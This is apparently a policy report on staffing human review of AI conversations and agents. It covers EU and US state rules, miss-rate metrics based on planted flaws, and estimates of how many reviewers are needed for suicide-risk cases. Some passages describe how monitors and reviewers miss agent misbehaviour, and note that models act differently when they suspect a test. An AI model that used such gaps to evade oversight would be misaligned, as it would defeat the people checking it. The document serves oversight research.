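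A regulator can enforce a general duty like this if it can get the company's records. U.S. Bank's own tests and memos were the best evidence that it had broken a rule requiring only "adequate staff". Companies that sign the code must record key decisions about managing risk and show those records to the EU's AI Office on request. If a manager turned down a request for more reviewers, the AI Office might be able to see that decision.

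The code also sets deadlines for an initial report when a model was involved in a serious incident:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health

If the five-day limit had applied to the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI would have had to report it by about August 17 instead of September 10. But the five days start when the company learns that its model was involved, so the limit would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to detect the breach. The code reduces such delays by requiring companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers.

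### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three as very similar, except that Illinois also requires audits. The laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

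Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. In both California and Illinois, the framework has to cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" and "internal governance practices". Neither phrase requires adequate staffing or a specific number of staff. But a company that promised in its framework to review every serious flag within a day would have to keep that promise. Regulators could enforce it, which gives companies a reason to leave numbers out.

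California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, but only 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

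Short reporting deadlines require some staff. If a company learns of an incident on Friday evening, a 72-hour deadline expires on Monday evening, so a team that works only on weekdays has one day to write the report. A 24-hour deadline requires someone on call every day of the year. This takes only a handful of people, and it does not affect how many others read flags.

The state laws also leave out most of the harm that reviewers of ChatGPT conversations look for. As Bot Mutiny explains, a "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also have certain causes, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Some smaller incidents count too, including a loss of control that injures someone. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would probably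 not qualify, because a person carried it out and the number of victims fell below the threshold. A company could apparently comply with all three laws without employing anyone to review conversations about suicide.

### What an Illinois auditor could examine

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess the company's "internal controls", including whether it has named senior people to implement the controls and given those people enough power. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that the signed law keeps the assessment of internal controls.

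The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, which could include staff rosters and records of backlogs. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. If 5,000 flags were awaiting review and the framework set no time limit, the auditor might mention the backlog without finding a violation. The audit's value for staffing therefore depends on how specific the framework is.

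The maximum fine under the Illinois bill is $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That would pay 30 reviewers $100,000 each for a year. It is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so a single fine would be a weak reason to hire hundreds of people.

Regulators also need staff to act on what companies send them. New York's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A 72-hour reporting deadline achieves little if the report sits in an inbox, as OpenAI's warning did in Australia.

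### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. The category covers search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

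Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer questions by searching the web. It is unclear how far the new duties extend to the many conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too.

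The label determines whether OpenAI has to publish its moderator numbers. Article 42 of the act requires both platforms and search engines to publish transparency reports every six months, but the paragraph on moderators, Article 42(2), applies only to "providers of very large online platforms". TikTok therefore has to disclose how many people moderate content in each official EU language. OpenAI does not, even though ChatGPT's search function has more than 80% as many EU users as TikTok. The Commission could extend the requirement to OpenAI by also designating ChatGPT as a platform, but that would be difficult because a platform under the act spreads its users' content to the public, and most chats are private.

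OpenAI's reports must still include indicators of how accurate its automated moderation is. These indicators could be more useful than a headcount if they covered harm that the moderation missed, which TikTok's published accuracy figure does not.

Article 41 requires a compliance function that is independent of operations and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources". Its head must be a senior manager who reports directly to the company's top management and cannot be removed without its approval. These staff check whether the company obeys the act but do not read flagged conversations, so OpenAI could have an excellent compliance function even if its review team were overwhelmed.

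Another part of Article 41 is more relevant to reviewers. It requires top management to ensure "adequate resources" for managing the risks the company identifies in its yearly assessment. Slaughter and May, a law firm, lists mental well-being among the subjects of that assessment. If OpenAI finds that long conversations can worsen a suicidal crisis, its managers will have to fund a response, though they could spend the money on better software instead of more reviewers.

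Outsiders will be able to check some of this. The act requires yearly independent audits, and approved researchers can request data to judge whether OpenAI's measures are adequate. They could ask, for example, how long flagged conversations about suicide wait for review.

### Publishing the miss rate

Pistillo and colleagues, whose figures on human review at Anthropic and OpenAI appeared earlier, propose two measures for the agents that AI companies use internally. The first is the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. The second is the time from an agent's action to its repair.

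To measure the first, testers would insert known problems, such as a code change that secretly gives attackers access, into the agents' ordinary work and count how many the company caught. American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fake images of weapons onto airport X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

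Suppose testers plant 200 flaws. Monitors flag 180, automated filters pass 100 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 90:

miss rate = (200 − 90) ÷ 200 = 55%

Of the other 110 flaws in the test, the monitors missed 20, the filters discarded 80 and the reviewers overlooked ten. If the filters are strict only because the company has too few reviewers to read what gets through, hiring more could recover many of the 80. If the filters misclassified the flaws, the company needs better filters.

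Pistillo and colleagues describe a missed flaw as one that neither monitors nor people identify. By that description, a company could count a flag that nobody read as a catch, and report a miss rate of 10% in this example instead of 55%. Counting unread flags this way could greatly change the rate at Anthropic, where people review very few of the flagged transcripts. A flaw should count as caught only when a person, or a system with the power to stop the agent, has acted on it.

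The second measure is the sum of three intervals: from the action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to repair. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the interval from review to repair was by far the longest. The interval from flag to review depends most directly on the number of reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in the total as a warning that reviewers are overwhelmed.

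Companies would have to publish the longest waits as well as the typical wait. If reviewers reach 95 of 100 flags within ten minutes and the other five after a week, the median wait is still under ten minutes. The measure also leaves out anything no monitor flagged, so it is informative only alongside the miss rate.

The same approach could work for ChatGPT, although the proposal does not cover it. Testers could write conversations in which an invented user plans an attack, send them through ordinary accounts, and see whether reviewers recommend calling the police and what managers decide. The managers' decision was the step that mattered most in the Tumbler Ridge case.

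### Borrowing from drug safety

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, call drug surveillance the closest precedent for tracking harms that depend on a user's age and stage of life. For instance, emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, so testing before release is unlikely to reveal it. They propose that independent bodies test models with simulated users and expert attackers, and keep monitoring them after release. The tests would cover every age group, because a company's own testers are mostly technical professionals who may not foresee how a child or a confused elderly person would respond.

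Only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release, according to one finding. So even in medicine, regulators have not extended the approach they use for drugs to most AI products. Companies that have a plan may also not have the staff to carry it out.

The drug system depends on a large flow of reports, which AI regulators do not have. Williams and Scurrell cite the Stanford AI Index's count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 149 in 2023. The FDA received more than two million reports in 2023. Drugs may well do more harm than AI, but drug companies also have to forward serious reactions they hear about, while AI companies have much narrower duties. The increase in AI incidents may also partly reflect the fact that journalists and lawyers now look for them.

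With a shared database, a regulator could apply the reporting ratio used for drugs to check whether delusions appear unusually often in reports about one chatbot. The regulator would also need investigators to follow up on its findings and the power to order changes.

There is still little research on how to run such monitoring. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) survey unsolved problems from planning to mitigation but leave out "Monitoring and Review" to keep the project manageable.

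### Grading companies without counting reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with C.

None of the 37 indicators counts monitoring staff. One covers how companies detect and control misbehaving models during internal use, and another covers how they report serious incidents. A company could do well on both by describing good procedures, even if it had too few people to follow them.

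In its survey, the institute asks companies how many full-time technical staff work on their safety research teams. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, saying that "10+" people work on the safety of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named or described their teams but did not say how large they were. Even complete answers would leave out most monitoring staff, because people who review flagged accounts are not researchers.

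Another question covers emergency plans, including a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Z.ai claimed to have both, and OpenAI described staff on call. Z.ai still received a D− overall, partly because it has not published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify what companies tell it. It also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the agent incidents of that summer.

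The survey would reveal much more about monitoring if it asked how many people review flags, how many flags they leave unread and what share of planted cases they find.

### Gaming, secrecy and small firms

Companies could improve their published figures without improving their monitoring. For example, making a detector less sensitive would shorten the wait for review. A miss rate would reveal this, unless the company planted easy flaws. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want independent assessors to examine the results. They also concede that such tests probably overstate real performance, and so understate the miss rate, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

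Secrecy is a harder problem, since a detailed account of what monitors miss would help anyone trying to avoid them. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Illinois lets companies redact their audit reports to protect trade secrets and security if they explain why. Pistillo and colleagues would accept confidential disclosure to the government. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, so that one state's office doesn't have to work alone.

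But secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether monitoring is adequate. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the published version of METR's assessment of Anthropic, the most extensive independent one so far, lacked most of the decisive evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the overall miss rate and give the details only to regulators, since an attacker who knows that a company misses 20% of planted flaws still doesn't know which ones.

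Small firms can fairly object to the cost of audits and planted tests, because designing 200 realistic flaws takes about as much work for a company with a thousand users as for one with a billion. Illinois's audits remain contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. Lawmakers have mostly responded with exemptions. The audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the European code lets smaller companies assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

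Revenue is a poor guide to how much monitoring a company needs. A free chatbot could have 100 million users and earn too little to require an audit, while a company that sells expensive software to a few hundred banks could earn enough to require one. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users is a better model for monitoring rules, because the number of conversations to monitor grows with the number of users.

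## Estimating the staff needed for a model with a billion users

For a chatbot with a billion weekly users, staffing ratios borrowed from elsewhere give anything from about 200 to 100,000 people. A workload estimate is more useful but still rough. For suicidal planning alone, a company might need about 580 people to check the most serious conversations day and night in 50 languages, even if an AI model read the flagged conversations first. Those people could still miss more than a quarter of the serious cases. Much of the estimate depends on numbers that AI companies don't publish.

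A billion users is slightly fewer than ChatGPT has. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than a billion weekly users, and IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, says an OpenAI executive put the number at 1.2 billion in November.

### Borrowing a ratio

TikTok has about 20 moderators per million users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 30, 2026. At TikTok's ratio, OpenAI would need about 3,700 moderators for the EU. With the earlier figure of 159.1 million users, it would have needed about 3,100.

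The table applies ratios from earlier sections to a billion users.

| Source of the ratio | Ratio | Staff for a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| ILO benchmark, rich countries | 1 per 10,000 workers | 100,000 |
| ILO benchmark, poorest countries | 1 per 40,000 workers | 25,000 |
| TikTok's EU moderators, 2026 | 1 per 50,600 users | about 19,800 |
| Facebook's moderators, 2020 | 1 per 167,000 users | about 6,000 |
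| OpenAI's safety staff, 2026 | 1 per 4.5 million users | about 220 |

These ratios don't apply directly to chatbots because a worker, a TikTok viewer and a chatbot user create different amounts of work for safety staff. Reviewing a private chat usually protects far fewer people than removing a public post. But everyone who uses a chatbot writes to it, while many TikTok users only watch.

The labour inspector ratio fits even less well. At 13 workers per workplace, 10,000 American workers are spread across about 770 workplaces, and an inspector who gets a dangerous saw repaired protects everyone who uses it. Chatbot users share a model rather than a workplace, so the nearest equivalent of a labour inspector is someone who tests the model for faults. The number of testers needed depends more on how many ways the model can fail than on how many people use it.

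### Counting the cases of one harm

A workload estimate needs a number of cases, and suicidal planning is one of the few harms for which OpenAI has published a rate. These are the assumptions for a first calculation:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1 billion | rounded down from OpenAI's figures |
| Users who show signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% a week | OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 |
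| Detector | finds every such user, with no false alarms | unrealistic, changed below |
| Review time | 10 minutes per user | invented for the example |
| Productive time | 30 hours per reviewer per week | invented, as in earlier examples |

That makes 1.5 million users a week. Reviewing all their cases would take 250,000 hours, the work of about 8,300 reviewers. If people read only the 1% of cases that software ranks as most serious, they would have 15,000 to review, which would take about 83 reviewers.

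ChatGPT already lets adult users name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), software detects the risk, and "a small team of specially trained people" reviews every case before any alert goes out. If 1% of a billion users signed up and were typical of all users, about 15,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week, the same caseload as in the example.

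Real detectors also raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the 0.15% figure, doesn't give the precision of OpenAI's detector. The number of flags is

flags = real cases × share the detector catches ÷ precision

The next table keeps the assumption that the detector catches every real case and changes the rest.

| Precision | Minutes per case | Share of flags that people read | Reviewers |
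|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | all | 8,300 |
| 50% | 10 | all | 16,700 |
| 100% | 10 | 1% | 83 |
| 50% | 10 | 1% | 167 |
| 10% | 10 | 1% | 833 |
| 10% | 20 | 1% | 1,670 |
| 10% | 20 | 10% | 16,700 |

The largest estimate is 200 times the smallest, even though every row describes the same 1.5 million people. A company can therefore use this method to justify almost any number of reviewers unless it publishes its precision, its time per case and the share of flags it leaves unread.

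Precision can also fall when a company tries to catch more harmful content. OpenAI has said that its software sometimes fails to block harmful content because it rates the content as less serious than it is, and that the company is adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but also send more harmless ones to reviewers.

### Nights, weekends and languages

OpenAI tries to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour, so someone has to be on duty at all times. Keeping one person on duty takes 5.6 full-time equivalents if each covers 30 hours a week.

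Only about 15 of the 83 reviewers in the example would therefore be on duty at a time, which could be enough if they all read every language. Facebook's moderators understood just over 50 languages in 2020, and keeping one reviewer on duty in each of 50 languages would take 280 people, more than three times as many as the workload alone requires. Reviewers for the less widely used languages would spend most of their shifts waiting for work.

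Some of that waiting is necessary. In the simple queue described earlier, if a lone reviewer takes 10 minutes per case and is busy 80% of the time, cases take 50 minutes on average from arrival to decision, and about 30% take more than an hour. To decide 95% of cases within an hour of arrival, the reviewer can be busy only about half the time.

Machine translation would let a company share reviewers between languages and hire far fewer of them. But a translation could lose the slang or dark humour that a reviewer needs to judge whether someone is joking about death. A company could test this by having native speakers review some of the same cases and comparing the decisions.

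### Sampling conversations that nobody flagged

These numbers don't show how many suicidal users the detector misses. The company could set a performance target for this, such as fewer than one in 100,000 unflagged conversations containing signs of suicidal planning. It could then check whether it meets the target by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

If a share *p* of unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that *n* random samples include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A company that finds no harm in *n* samples can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

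To show that fewer than one in 100,000 conversations are harmful, reviewers would have to read 300,000 and find no harmful ones. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for seven reviewers. If they found one harmful conversation, the upper limit on the rate would rise to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of conversations read, and they would need to read roughly 474,000 to meet the same target.

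Whether the target is strict enough depends on how much people use the model. If a billion users have five conversations each a week, and 1.5 million of those conversations show suicidal planning, a target of one missed conversation in 100,000 allows about 50,000 misses a week, or about 3% of the conversations that show suicidal planning. A company that would accept a miss rate of 20% would need only 50,000 samples, which one or two reviewers could read in a year.

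Software scores can make the search more efficient. In the Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues, a tweet with a score in the top 3.2% was about 16 times as likely to be hateful as one chosen at random from the whole day. A company could sample high-scoring unflagged conversations more heavily and correct for this when it calculates the overall rate. It would still have to sample low-scoring conversations, because about half of the hateful tweets in the audit scored below that top 3.2%.

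Random sampling is unlikely to find extremely rare harms. If 100 of the five billion weekly conversations involved planning a murder, a sample of 300,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including even one.

### Planting cases with known answers

For very rare harms, a company can write its own test conversations and check whether its monitoring catches them, as Apollo proposes for AI agents. If the monitoring function catches all 300 planted murder plans, the same 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for similar cases. Reading them at 10 minutes each takes 50 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for the random sample.

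A small number of planted cases provides much weaker evidence. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if an annotator missed any of them. This catches careless work, but an annotator who missed 20% of such tweets would still have a 41% chance of passing a batch.

Planted cases also test only for harms that the staff have thought of. While OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and influence operations, they would have had no reason to plant a conversation about delusions. Reading random conversations could have shown them that problem. A company therefore needs planted cases for rare, known dangers and random samples for common or unexpected ones.

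### How well AI models do review work

AI models can already do much of the initial review. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared AI judges' and clinicians' ratings of chatbot responses to people at risk of suicide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 77.4% of the responses that clinicians agreed had a high potential for harm, and GPT-5.2 identified 84.9%. The judges also raised false alarms. In the most common disagreement between GPT-4o, an older model, and a clinician, GPT-4o rated a response as having a high potential for harm and the clinician rated it as best practice.

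These models are no longer the strongest, so a current one may miss less. They were also rating a chatbot's responses, which is a different task from judging how much danger a user is in. Any measure of a model's accuracy is also uncertain because clinicians disagree with each other. OpenAI reports that its experts reached the same conclusion about a response only 71% to 77% of the time.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested how well AI models judge which content is safe for advertisers. Professional reviewers scored higher than every model in every category. The paper suggests having AI filter content first and people check it afterwards. That division of work is still sensible, even though the scores are out of date.

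The number of reviewers a model needs can depend more on how well it recognises its own doubtful decisions than on its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, so the first system would need about a third more reviewers.

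*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) decides when to involve a person by comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a review. If a 10-minute review costs $5 and the company values avoiding a mistake at $1,000, the model should send a reviewer any case it has more than a 0.5% chance of getting wrong. The method works only if the model can estimate that chance, and the paper's estimates were more cost-effective than existing ones.

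The best detector also depends on how rare the harm is. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of AI moderators, compares them with this formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Suppose a model has a billion weekly users and 0.15% of them are at risk. One detector wrongly flags 1% of the other users and misses 40% of those at risk, while a more sensitive one wrongly flags 5% and misses 10%. The sensitive detector is better only if a miss is at least 89 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably say a miss is that bad when the risk is suicide. But the sensitive detector would raise about 50 million false alarms a week instead of 10 million, and only software could sort through that many.

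Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, recommend a similar division of work for hospitals. They add that the AI judges also need checking, which takes up some of the staff time that automation saves.

### How well people check

People miss many harmful cases when most of what they see is harmless. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images.

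Taking a majority vote among several students made this worse. If each reviewer independently has a 48.9% chance of recognising a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two out of three do so is 48.4%. Adding two more reviewers helps only when the average reviewer is right more often than wrong. If a company's reviewers miss half of the serious cases, it could triple its staff and have three people vote on each case without catching any more of them.

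The students were not trained reviewers, and they got no feedback during the main test. Epping and colleagues then tested a remedy on an app where people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Some participants also got feedback on practice images, half of which showed cancerous cells, and they missed fewer cases than participants whose practice images included only 20% with cancerous cells. Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. An AI company could use planted cases in the same way, telling reviewers straight away whether they were right.

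An AI model's work is also hard to check because it usually looks good. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily noticed errors that made a test fail. They often missed silent errors while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not reveal the fault. In earlier interviews, one user described becoming "mindless" after seeing the AI do a good job. A reviewer who reads accurate AI summaries all week could easily become inattentive too.

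The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A company should therefore make rejecting the AI's summary as easy as accepting it, and should not set quotas that punish reviewers for opening the full conversation.

Kellogg and colleagues advise hospitals to have professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI, so they keep their skills. If reviewers spent two of their 30 hours a week on such practice, the company would need about 7% more of them.

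### The estimate with an AI model reading first

A more realistic estimate for suicidal planning assumes that 15,000 of the 1.5 million users are in serious danger and need a person's attention that week. It also assumes that the AI model catches 80% of them, roughly the rate at which AI judges recognised harmful responses, and that one in four of the cases it passes on is serious. The 15,000 and the one in four are guesses.

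1. The AI model passes on 12,000 serious cases and 36,000 others, or 48,000 in all.
2. At 10 minutes each, they take 8,000 hours a week, which keeps about 48 reviewers busy at any moment.
3. To leave 20% of their time free for busy periods, the company needs 60 reviewers on duty. If nearly all cases come in ten large languages, these 60 cover those languages.
4. Another 40 reviewers on duty cover one smaller language each.
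5. Keeping 100 people on duty around the clock takes 560 full-time equivalents.
6. Each week, people also read 3,000 random cases that the AI model dismissed and 300 planted ones. This adds 550 hours, or about 18 people.

The total is about 580 people. It would rise to about 1,080 if only one in ten of the cases passed on were serious, or to about 900 if each case took 20 minutes instead of 10. It would fall to about 350 if translation worked well enough that the smaller languages didn't need separate reviewers.

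Using the AI model requires far fewer reviewers than the 8,300 needed to read every case, but the model misses 3,000 people in serious danger each week. If reviewers recognise 90% of the serious cases they read, the whole process misses 28% of all serious cases. If they did only as well as the students who sorted blood cells, it would miss about 60% with the same staff.

This estimate covers one kind of harm. Violence, fraud and child abuse would each need reviewers, and the company also needs people to handle appeals, investigate organised misuse and maintain the detectors. Adding up separate estimates would overstate the total, because one night reviewer for a language with few speakers could handle several kinds of case.

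### Would a safer model need fewer reviewers?

The main objection to hiring hundreds of reviewers is that spending the money on making the model safer would do more good. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses about self-harm and suicide by 65%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations.

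Suppose 5% of the 1.5 million users at risk get a bad response each week. Cutting that rate by 65% would prevent about 49,000 bad responses a week. Reading that many would take about 270 reviewers, who would first have to find the responses and would usually see them after the user had. The objection is right about faults that the model repeats with many users, and a company should fix the model before hiring people to monitor it for those faults.

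But a better response doesn't remove the user's distress, so the number of people who may need a friend or an ambulance stays about the same. It also does little to stop a user who plans to hurt someone else and ignores the model's refusal. Retraining can therefore reduce the need to check the model's responses without reducing the need to check on these users.

Retraining a model also takes people. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the update, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses. Verifying a safer model also takes more samples. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that fewer than 5% of responses are bad takes 60 samples with no failures, while showing that fewer than 0.1% are bad takes 3,000.

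Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between people who correct single outputs as they happen and people who study many outputs to redesign the system. If reviewers notice that the model handles suicidal teenagers badly late at night, for example, someone needs the time and authority to change how it responds. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so create only an illusion of control.

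### The privacy cost of reading more

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and adding reviewers means strangers read more of what they say. Someone who expects this may stop confiding in the chatbot, including about suicide, and then neither the model nor a reviewer can help.

In the estimate above, people read the conversations of 48,000 users each week, and 36,000 of those users were not in serious danger. That is about 1.9 million intrusions a year. The random sample of 300,000 conversations would be smaller, but if the true rate were one in 100,000, about 299,997 of them would be harmless, and those users would have done nothing to attract attention. Planted cases don't intrude on anyone's privacy because they contain no user's words.

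OpenAI says that reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. A Trusted Contact alert gives only the general reason for concern, not the conversation. These rules limit what happens to the information afterwards, but the reviewer has still read it. Removing names from a random sample would protect users further, and the company could still estimate a rate without knowing who wrote what.

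It could also sample only users who agree to take part. This would be fairer, but people who plan to hurt someone are unlikely to volunteer, so the sample would underestimate that harm. Sampling volunteers would probably work better for measuring faults in the model's responses, which affect volunteers too.

Privacy and accuracy can conflict within a single case. A reviewer who reads one message in two minutes sees little of a person's life but may mistake a short story for a threat. Reading months of conversations would settle more cases, but it would invade the user's privacy far more and take much more staff time. A reasonable rule is to start with the flagged passage and open more only if it leaves a serious doubt.

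The privacy objection is stronger against having people read all 1.5 million cases than against having a small team read the most serious ones. Most of the cases need a good response from the model more than they need human review. More precise software would ease the conflict between privacy and monitoring, because each false alarm it removes saves ten minutes of work and leaves one more private conversation unread.
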